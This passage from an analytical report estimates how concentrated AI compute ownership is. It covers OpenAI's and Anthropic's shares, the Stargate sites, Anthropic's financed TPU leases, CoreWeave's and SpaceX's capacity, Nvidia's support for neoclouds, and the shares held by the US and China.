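The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the compute running worldwide at that date if chips took three months to install, and 51% if they took six. In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Its later estimates are consistent with that conclusion if installation took three months, but not if it took six.

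Smaller developers, companies running free downloadable models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements probably used much of the rest. AI for images, biology and robotics also needs these chips. Nobody outside Microsoft and Amazon knows how much compute they use for their own models.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the more reliable ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI used to estimate its number of chips. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a similar result. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. If it does, the estimate should be up to 30% lower.

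The evidence on Anthropic's compute is more indirect. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap.

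These figures leave out the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks that including them would add roughly 25% to each developer's total, which would raise the five developers' share of the world's compute by about five percentage points. That share would still be well below the 71% that the five largest owners held.

### Spending in 2026

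Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI still planned to spend more in 2026, about $50 billion on compute, while Anthropic would spend about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matched its third.

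Revenue has paid for much of this growth. Epoch AI (2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's compute costs fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter, after rising almost 150% in the second, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to $5 billion of short-term compute. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% earlier in the year, and capacity at short notice probably costs even more. Anthropic's computing capacity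 may therefore have grown more slowly than its spending.

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, the two together would have close to 12 million H100e, about four times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. The world's stock should be a little over 50 million H100e by then, so the two developers would be using about 22% of all the AI compute ever sold, up from about 15%.

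### Josh You's illustration

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, has worked out where such growth could lead. Suppose two developers use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

Share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

At these growth rates, they would use 41% of the world's compute after two and a half years, 84% after five years, and 100% after about five years and seven months, so the two rates cannot both last longer than that.

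The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates:

| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 41% | 84% |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 32% | 50% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 20% | 20% |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 65% | Impossible (100% after 3.4 years) |

You presents the first row as a naive illustration. For it to come true, the developers would need, among other things, enough money. Chips deliver about 37% more performance per dollar each year, so quadrupling compute each year would require spending to grow about 2.9 times a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend a combined $79 billion in 2026, they would have to spend about $5.6 trillion in 2030.

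Other users would also have to give up capacity, or at least take little of the new supply. Many of them have long-term cloud contracts, and Google and Meta need chips for advertising and their own AI labs. A developer can sometimes take over another company's capacity, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data center from SpaceX. But the two leaders' share would stop rising if Google, Meta or the companies that serve free downloadable models grew just as fast, which they could.

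Even if all of this worked out, the developers' growth would eventually have to slow to the pace of chip production. A developer can grow faster than the world's stock of compute only by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%. After that, quadrupling the developers' compute would require quadrupling the world's stock. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027, sustaining that growth would take about $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $8.5 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly 7% of the world's present economic output. You thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

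The five-year result therefore seems unlikely, but a share of 30% to 40% by 2028 is plausible. This growth would not necessarily change who owns the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic rented all their compute from hyperscalers, a few companies could use most of the world's compute while a slightly different group owned it.

### Stargate

Stargate is the best-known attempt by a developer to have compute built for it. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, announced it at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). That September, OpenAI named five more sites, which would give it access to more than 7 gigawatts within three years, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B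 Stargate Venture*.

By April 2026, the program had seven US sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The chip owners in this table come from the companies' announcements in 2025, and the dates are Epoch AI's projections from April:

| Site | Developer of the buildings | Owner of the chips | Planned power (GW) | Planned compute (million H100e) | Completion |
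|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 | 1.0 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 | 4.2 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 | 4.6 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 | 2.9 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 | 2.6 | Late 2028 |
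| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 | 2.5 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Under 0.3 | Unknown |

OpenAI will use all seven sites but did not plan to own the chips at any of them. The sites' developers, or the investors behind them, generally keep the buildings and lease them out. In New Mexico, for example, a Blue Owl subsidiary is responsible for construction, Oracle is the main tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. The 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI plans to lease in southern Ohio is separate from the Lordstown project and much larger.

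Almost two years after the announcement, only Abilene is running at large scale, with about an eighth of the seven sites' planned power. It is nearly finished, and OpenAI has already trained a frontier model there, according to *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Shackelford County is next, and in late November Oracle expected the handover of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks there to finish within weeks.

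OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. The change took business away from Oracle, but the five-firm share would have been the same either way because one hyperscaler replaced another.

New Mexico has had the most serious trouble. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will hold 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, at a cost of $66.3 billion, but nothing was operating there in July. The campus will generate its power with gas-fed fuel cells but does not yet have a secure gas supply. In September, Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. The notice would let Oracle delay its payments if the campus missed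 its 2028 target, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle says the project is on schedule.

Wisconsin's regulator had not approved the power lines for the Port Washington site by early October, and the site could miss its planned start in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026). Lordstown has banned future data centers, and some residents oppose the Michigan site. Disputes among Stargate's partners over governance and ownership have also caused delays, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). Projects abroad have had mixed results, with cutbacks in Britain and Norway.

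Oracle's ability to pay for its OpenAI buildout was another worry, but it has become less urgent. Oracle sold $10 billion of shares in early November and borrowed another $10 billion at 7% to 8.5% interest, and it now considers the buildout fully funded. Its contract with OpenAI reportedly covers $300 billion of computing capacity over five years, starting in 2027.

If the hyperscaler Oracle completes its five sites, it will own about 15 million H100e there, or around 85% of the US compute planned for Stargate, OpenAI's biggest program. Those 15 million H100e equal three-quarters of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

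Oracle may not own all of those chips, however. It says the vast majority of its contracts involve prepayment, customers who bring their own hardware, or similar arrangements that require no further investment from Oracle. If OpenAI supplied its own chips at some of the later Stargate sites, it would own millions of H100e that Oracle would have owned under the 2025 announcements.

### OpenAI's campus in Georgia

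OpenAI has taken a larger role in its next big project. It is designing and developing Project Camellia, a data center near Savannah, Georgia, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. Georgia Power will supply 3.2 gigawatts in stages between 2028 and 2032. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI in Georgia* that the project surprised many residents because nondisclosure agreements had kept the negotiations secret.

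OpenAI has promised to invest $20 billion in the Georgia county and expects the full campus to cost over $30 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That amount is too small to include the chips, since at Bernstein's prices the computing hardware for 3.2 gigawatts would cost $86 billion, on top of about $41 billion for land, buildings, power equipment and cooling.

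The ownership of the campus is undecided. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute strategy, said the company was looking for partners to help finance and build it and might operate part of it itself. OpenAI wants to lead the design because it learned from earlier projects how to build faster and more cheaply. Regardless of who owns the buildings, OpenAI would own compute in Georgia only if it bought the chips or leased them from a financing company.

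If the Georgia campus grows steadily between 2028 and 2032, about half of it will be running by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's projection for New Mexico works out to 2.9 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, and allowing for cooling, half of the Georgia campus would hold about 4 million H100e.

### Anthropic's chips and data centers

The best evidence of what Anthropic owns is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By June 30, it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier.

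Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion in October, and a week later Rijo found $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus. The prospectus measures commitments in several overlapping ways, so adding the figures together counts some of the money twice.

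Most of the compute Anthropic uses belongs to its suppliers. As of May, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, Amazon $100 billion over ten years and Broadcom $63 billion by 2027, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). The Google and Amazon payments average about $50 billion a year. If the Broadcom hardware lasts five years, it costs about $13 billion a year, a fifth of the total for the three suppliers.

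Anthropic wants that fraction to grow. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors and customers, but they are also its competitors, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs." As an alternative, Anthropic leases chips directly and has other companies run them in dedicated data centers, through a program called Anthropic Direct. The first of these data centers opened in 2026.

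Anthropic legally owns very little of this compute. AI XPV Platform, the financing company that buys the TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of their $34.5 billion by summer 2027, in stages as the racks arrive. After a default, Broadcom could lease the racks itself or organize their sale.

The buildings have separate owners. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the data center and lease it to Fluidstack, a data center operator, for an initial ten years. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. For future sites, Anthropic has partnered with funds managed by Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that the funds and GIC would own the venture,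 Theseus Infrastructure, which will lease data centers to Anthropic.

This table applies the definition of ownership used here to each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Owner of the buildings | Holder of title to the chips | Whose compute it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, New Mexico | Developer or its investors | Oracle | Oracle's |
| OpenAI's Georgia campus | Undecided | Undecided | OpenAI's if it buys the chips or leases them from a financing company |
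| Anthropic's TPU racks | Several developers | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic's |
| Theseus data centers | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Not announced | Anthropic's if it leases the chips directly |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's |

Forlini puts the payments on Anthropic Direct's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The first $34.5 billion of financing bought a little over a gigawatt of TPUs. If all the lease payments were for similar hardware, they would cover nearly 4 gigawatts. By Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt site holds about 626,000 TPUs. The TPUs Broadcom shipped in its third quarter averaged 2.5 H100e each. At that average, 4 gigawatts would come to about 6 million H100e, slightly more than Google's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

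Broadcom and its financial partners describe the AI XPV deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. At the same ratio, 20 gigawatts would support about 31 million H100e. But this is still a goal, in a market that barely existed a year ago, and it depends on developers keeping up their payments.

### Whether developer ownership reduces concentration

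The effect on concentration depends on who would otherwise have owned the chips. The next table uses the earlier illustrative split among the hyperscalers, in which Google has 25% of the world's compute, Microsoft 17%, Meta 12%, Amazon 11% and Oracle 6%. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 40% of the total and own equal amounts. The HHI column covers only these seven companies:

| Case | Hyperscalers' share | Five-firm share | HHI |
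|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers rent everything | 71% | 71% | 1,215 |
| Each owns 5%, in place of hyperscalers | 61% | 61% | 947 |
| Each owns 10%, in place of hyperscalers | 51% | 59% | 827 |
| Each owns 20%, in place of hyperscalers | 31% | 64% | 1,032 |
| Each owns 10%, in place of smaller owners | 71% | 75% | 1,415 |

When developers replace hyperscalers as owners of compute, the hyperscalers' share falls by the full amount that the developers gain. The five-firm share falls by the same amount at first, but by less once the developers are big enough to join the five largest owners. It reaches its lowest point, about 58%, when each developer owns a little over 8% of the world's compute, and then rises. The HHI returns to its starting level when each developer owns about 23%.

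In the last row, the developers outbid neoclouds and other small buyers for scarce chips. The hyperscalers then keep their share, and concentration rises by both measures.

The middle rows are closer to what is happening. Google owned every TPU that Broadcom made through 2025, so the ones Anthropic leases would probably have gone into Google's data centers otherwise. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft and Oracle, so chips it acquired for itself would mostly replace theirs. Some would replace chips at neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which also rents to both developers, so the five-firm share would fall a little less than the table shows.

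Based on the deals described above, Anthropic and OpenAI could together own roughly 8% to 20% of the world's AI compute in 2030. The low end is 14 million H100e out of a world stock of 185 million, counting 6 million for Anthropic and 4 million for OpenAI in each of Georgia and southern Ohio. The high end would require Broadcom's partners to finance all 20 gigawatts, nearly every project to finish on time, and OpenAI to choose to own its chips. Both percentages would be lower if annual additions keep growing, because the world stock would then exceed 185 million.

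If AI developers own compute, the hyperscalers' share and the five-firm share should both be lower through 2030 than if developers only rented it. Developer ownership would raise overall concentration only if OpenAI and Anthropic came to own close to half of the world's compute or grew mainly at the expense of smaller owners. Oracle's growth from the Stargate contracts will offset part of the decline.

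Counting AI XPV Platform's chips as Anthropic's is debatable, because the financing company holds title to them. Counting them as the financing company's would lower the hyperscalers' share by the same amount, since Google would not own them under either rule. The choice matters more for the five-firm share. If each new deal used a separate financing company, each might be too small to rank among the five largest owners, and ownership would look less concentrated even though Anthropic ran all the chips.

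## Neoclouds, SpaceX and other new private owners

Neoclouds and SpaceX already own many chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic are only beginning to acquire them. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave and SpaceX each had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, almost as much as OpenAI was using nine months earlier. These companies lower the five-firm share only if they grow faster than the hyperscalers, and only while they stay independent and solvent.

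### How a neocloud works

A neocloud usually finds a customer before it buys the chips. A typical project has five steps:

1. A large customer signs a contract to rent a set amount of capacity for several years. It normally has to pay even if it leaves the chips idle.
2. The neocloud borrows most of the cost of the hardware, with the contract and the chips as security.
3. It buys the chips and installs them, often in a data center that it leases. CoreWeave needed about three months for this in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.
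4. The customer pays rent, which has to cover the loan, electricity, space and staff. The neocloud keeps anything left over.
5. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owns the chips and can rent them out again or sell them.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of hardware with $200 million of its own money and a five-year loan of $800 million at 7.9%, the average interest rate on CoreWeave's debt. It then owes the lender:

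$800 million × 0.079 ÷ (1 − 1.079⁻⁵) = $200 million a year

If the rent is $350 million a year and running costs are $100 million, the neocloud keeps $50 million a year. That is a 7.9% return on its own $200 million, no better than the lender's return and with much more risk. To earn more, it needs the chips to bring in money after the first contract ends. If the site got its electricity six months late, the neocloud would owe $100 million, half of what it invested, before it collected any rent.

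### CoreWeave in the third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave is much bigger and more complicated than this example, but it has the same basic finances. The table combines figures from its quarterly report and results announcement, as given by Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, and Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026):

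| Item | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power in operation | Over 1.7 GW |
| Power under contract | Over 4.6 GW |
| Backlog of contracted revenue | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $46.9 billion |
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Share of revenue from the two largest customers | 30% and 24% |

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts customers have signed, has more than doubled from $55.6 billion a year earlier, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. It equals about nine years of revenue at the current rate. But CoreWeave earns this money only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it working.

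CoreWeave has yet to bring online about 2.9 gigawatts of its contracted power. At Bernstein's figure of $26.8 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware alone would cost about $78 billion, two-thirds more than CoreWeave's current total debt.

CoreWeave's operating income covered only a quarter of its interest. It expects interest to rise to between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. It can borrow more cheaply when a customer's contract backs the loan. Dina reports that a planned loan of this kind should cost 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds, and that the company does not intend to issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027.

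Global Data Center Hub found that most of CoreWeave's debt, $41.6 billion, is recourse debt. If a project fails and the assets behind its loan don't cover what is owed, the lenders can demand repayment from CoreWeave itself.

Customers are becoming another source of funding. In the third quarter, their payments for future service added $2.1 billion to CoreWeave's cash, slightly more than its entire operating cash flow, while the company spent $9.4 billion on equipment. It expects another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including over $3 billion for equipment already running.

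CoreWeave now depends less on a single customer. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to the annual report quoted in *Primary documents*. CoreWeave does not name its largest customers in its latest report, and Sean warns that "Customer A" may refer to different companies in different reports. Still, the largest customer's share fell from 67% to 30% in a year. Customers outside the top two paid about $1.7 billion in the quarter, more than CoreWeave's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

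Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has similar concentration, with 33% of its revenue from its largest customer.

### How much of the world's compute neoclouds own

CoreWeave held a little over 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the holdings of the other neoclouds are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as major neoclouds and says there are at least dozens more. It does not estimate their sizes and groups them with research laboratories, companies that buy chips for their own use, and other small owners.

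Neoclouds had at most about 16% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers had 71%, China about 10%, CoreWeave 4% and SpaceX 3%, which leaves about 12% for everyone else. The 16% assumes that other neoclouds owned all of this remainder, on top of CoreWeave's 4%. If they owned between a third and two-thirds of it, neoclouds as a group would have had 8% to 12%.

The remainder is uncertain because it includes every error in the other estimates. If the hyperscalers had 66% instead of 71%, for example, small owners would have 17%.

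Power figures can also be misleading. Crusoe, which calls itself an AI cloud company, developed the Abilene site. Adding that site's gigawatt to Crusoe's own cloud business would count Oracle's compute as a neocloud's. Government-sponsored projects cause a similar problem because private companies, including neoclouds, own most of the chips in them.

The best evidence for 2026 is CoreWeave's power capacity, which grew from 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 to 1.5 gigawatts in June, according to The Energy Mag. The company expects to end the year with over 1.85 gigawatts, about 2.2 times as much as a year earlier, while the world's stock of compute should grow about 2.65 times.

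CoreWeave's new chips do more computation per watt than its old ones, which should make up most of the difference. To keep its share of the world's compute, the company needs about 1,400 H100e for each megawatt it adds. The large Blackwell sites at Abilene and Atlanta have about 1,200 per megawatt, and Epoch AI projects about 2,900 for the New Mexico campus, which will presumably use newer chips. CoreWeave would keep its share if roughly an eighth of its new capacity were as efficient as New Mexico's and the rest matched Abilene and Atlanta. If it added nothing newer than Blackwell, its share would fall to 3.9%.

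CoreWeave expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about 4% of the world's spending on AI hardware and data centers, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. It also accounts for about 4% of the existing stock of AI compute, so it is growing at about the same pace as the market, even though its revenue rose 168% in a year.

The other neoclouds could have gained or lost a few percentage points of the world's compute in 2026 without anyone outside the industry knowing. Nvidia's sales grew faster among smaller customers in the quarter that ended in January, which suggests that small owners were gaining share at the start of the year, but those customers also include governments, AI developers and ordinary businesses. Neoclouds probably still own around a tenth of the world's compute.

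### Nvidia's support for new buyers

Nvidia would be worse off if it had only five customers, all large enough to demand discounts or design their own chips. A neocloud buys too few chips to justify designing its own, and it has little bargaining power.

Nvidia has three main ways to help. The first is to buy shares. It invested in CoreWeave before CoreWeave went public and bought another $2 billion of its shares in January 2026. The cash helps directly, and an investment from the supplier may reassure lenders.

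Nvidia also promises to rent capacity that its customers can't sell. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had to buy its unsold capacity through April 2032, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia pays only for capacity that other customers don't want, and those payments would give CoreWeave some income to repay its loans. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio similarly protects a landlord.

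The allocation of scarce chips is probably the most powerful of the three. If its chips arrive a year late, a neocloud with a customer and a loan earns nothing from them that year. CoreWeave already has several racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips running together, which could reflect early access or fast installation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company tries to allocate its chips fairly. Outsiders can't check this because Nvidia does not publish what each customer ordered and received.

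Critics call this support circular, because Nvidia's money can come back to it as payment for chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud, which borrows $4 billion more and spends all $5 billion on Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia keeps 70% of the price after manufacturing costs, it makes $3.5 billion on the sale, so it comes out ahead even if its shares become worthless. Investors could then mistake sales that depend partly on Nvidia's own funding for independent demand.

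For CoreWeave, the amounts are too small to support the strong version of this charge. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase is about 5% of CoreWeave's 2026 spending. The $6.3 billion order averages less than $1 billion a year, or about 7% of CoreWeave's expected 2026 revenue. Nvidia also pays only for capacity that no one else buys. Most of CoreWeave's money comes from customers and lenders.

The charge is harder to dismiss for longer chains of payments. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, and CoreWeave buys from Nvidia. OpenAI has a lot of revenue of its own, so Nvidia is not simply paying itself, but Nvidia supports both its customer CoreWeave and CoreWeave's customer OpenAI. If demand for AI were much weaker than expected, all three would suffer.

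Nvidia's investments in neoclouds affect who owns the chips, whether or not the financing is circular. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so investing in a neocloud adds little to its total sales. Mostly, the neocloud gets chips that a hyperscaler might otherwise have bought. Nvidia's support therefore lowers the five-firm share for now, though some of the companies it has helped might not survive without it.

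### SpaceX and the Colossus data centers

SpaceX became a large owner of compute when it absorbed xAI in early 2026. The merger gave it the Colossus data centers, with about 550,000 H100e, but did not change how concentrated ownership was.

The merged company soon began renting out part of this capacity to other developers. Fortune (2026) reported the number of chips and the monthly fees in two large contracts. The other terms come from the passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) and from Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*:

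| Customer | Nvidia GPUs | Monthly fee | End date | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | June 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice after the first year |

At full capacity, Anthropic pays about $5.30 per GPU-hour and Google about $11.50. Google probably pays more because it gets newer chips. But even if each of its GPUs counts as 2.5 H100e, Google pays about $4.60 per H100e-hour, three times what SemiAnalysis estimates an H100-hour costs a neocloud. Customers seem to be paying a large premium to get capacity immediately.

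Even Google was short of chips. A Google representative told The Next Web that the deal was a short-term way to get "bridge capacity" while demand for Gemini Enterprise exceeded expectations.

The rentals helped raise revenue in the SpaceX segment that includes its AI business from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic's full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Google's contract started in October, so it should add to revenue in the fourth quarter.

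SpaceX is spending money faster than it comes in. It expects capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Even excluding rockets and satellites, SpaceX may spend almost as much on AI in those three months as CoreWeave does in a year.

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity, the power its equipment is designed to draw, at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). By late November, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 H100e and Colossus 1 had about 300,000. Together, they would make up a little over 3% of the world's compute at the end of the year, about the same as SpaceX's share a year earlier.

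The share would be much higher if SpaceX met its target. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the company would have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation. If all the chips outside Colossus 1 count as 2.5 H100e each, SpaceX would own about 3.3 million H100e, or 6% of the world's compute. It would need to install almost half of the GPUs in December, and it is still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them all.

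SpaceX's plans for 2027 are far bigger. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported that the company now expects about 13 gigawatts that year, and found 3.6 gigawatts under construction. They think SpaceX can reach its target and have identified sites for over 9 gigawatts. They estimate that 13 gigawatts roughly equals all the data center capacity Google had built by 2026.

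Money may be a tighter limit than land or construction. At Bernstein's price, 13 gigawatts would cost about $510 billion. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. If SpaceX spent $40 billion every quarter from October 2026 to the end of 2027, all of it on AI, the $200 billion total would pay for about 5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from partners, or from customers that bring their own chips, in which case SpaceX would not own that compute.

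Even 5 gigawatts would probably make SpaceX one of the five largest owners. At the New Mexico campus's ratio of compute to power, and allowing for cooling, 5 gigawatts would power about 13 million H100e, equal to a quarter of the world's expected stock at the end of 2026.

### Whether new owners spread ownership

By the definition used here, neoclouds and SpaceX make ownership less concentrated than it would be if hyperscalers had bought the same chips. Critics doubt that these companies are independent enough for the difference to matter, or that it will last.

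The new owners' dependence on hyperscalers is the most serious problem. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so some of the neoclouds' chips are extra capacity for Microsoft. Google described its SpaceX deal as a bridge, which suggests that it plans to rely on its own data centers later. If hyperscalers rent mainly because they can't build fast enough, neoclouds could lose these customers when construction catches up.

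Developers are a more lasting source of demand, but OpenAI and Anthropic are starting to acquire their own chips. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and Google in making AI models, which gives both a reason to find another supplier.

Reliance on Nvidia also limits new owners' independence. Neoclouds that buy from Nvidia are separate owners in the statistics, but they all need its approval to grow. Nvidia has less power over the chips they already have, since it can't easily take those back. Google is also becoming an alternative supplier.

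Supporters of the claim point out that owning the chips lets these companies choose who uses them, at least once a contract ends. Many investors feared that old chips would be worth little by then. Fortune (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave was renting out older chips at prices last seen years earlier. CoreWeave's management said that its prices for chips from the H100's generation and the one before it were 30% to 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. High prices for old chips partly reflect the shortage, so this evidence may not apply to 2030.

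CoreWeave doesn't have much freedom to change customers yet. Advance commitments accounted for 98% of its third-quarter revenue, so very little of its capacity is available to anyone else. SpaceX has more freedom because it can end Anthropic's contract with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic can do the same, which makes the contract poor security for a loan. A new owner generally has to choose between long contracts that help it borrow and short ones that let it change customers.

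CoreWeave's size makes it less likely to disappear than a small start-up, but its debt makes it fragile. Its shares lost more than 40% of their value in October amid fears of an AI bubble, according to *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) in the Austrian business magazine *trend*. If a neocloud fails, a hyperscaler might be the only buyer with enough cash for its chips. Even without a failure, if one of the five hyperscalers bought CoreWeave, the five-firm share would rise by about four percentage points. If they bought every neocloud, it would rise by 8 to 12 points.

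Concentration also depends on which newcomers grow. If SpaceX's share of the world's compute rose from 3% to 10%, and the five hyperscalers lost share in proportion to their size, the hyperscalers' combined share would fall from 71% to 64%. The five-firm share would fall only to about 69%, because SpaceX would replace Oracle among the five largest owners. If dozens of small neoclouds gained the same seven points instead, the five-firm share would fall to 64%.

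## States as owners of compute

Neoclouds and SpaceX answer to private shareholders, but governments sponsor some of the largest data centers planned outside the United States. Figures for countries are harder to compare than those for companies, because a country's share of the world's compute can refer to the chips on its territory, those its companies own, or those its government owns or pays for.

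### Chips in a country and chips its companies own

The rest of the AI supply chain has the same ambiguity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) attributes nine positions in that chain to Swiss companies but only one to production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Neither kind of position proves government control.

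For AI compute, the figures look like this:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the country, chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Compute its companies own, end of 2025 | At least 78% | Just over 5%, or about 9% with smuggled chips |
| Compute its government owns | Very little | Unknown |

The first row comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An older dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put 75% of computing performance in the United States and 15% in China in early 2025, but it misses most of the world's capacity.

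American companies own more compute than the United States contains. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX together own 78% of the world's compute, so the total for all American companies is higher. Even if American companies owned every chip in the country, they would own another 6% of the world's compute abroad, which is a third of the compute outside the United States and China.

The United States is extending its lead as the location of AI compute. It received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. In the same data, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

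China's two ownership figures differ mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's 5% includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally, about 1.2 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's compute, close to the 10% in the customs data.

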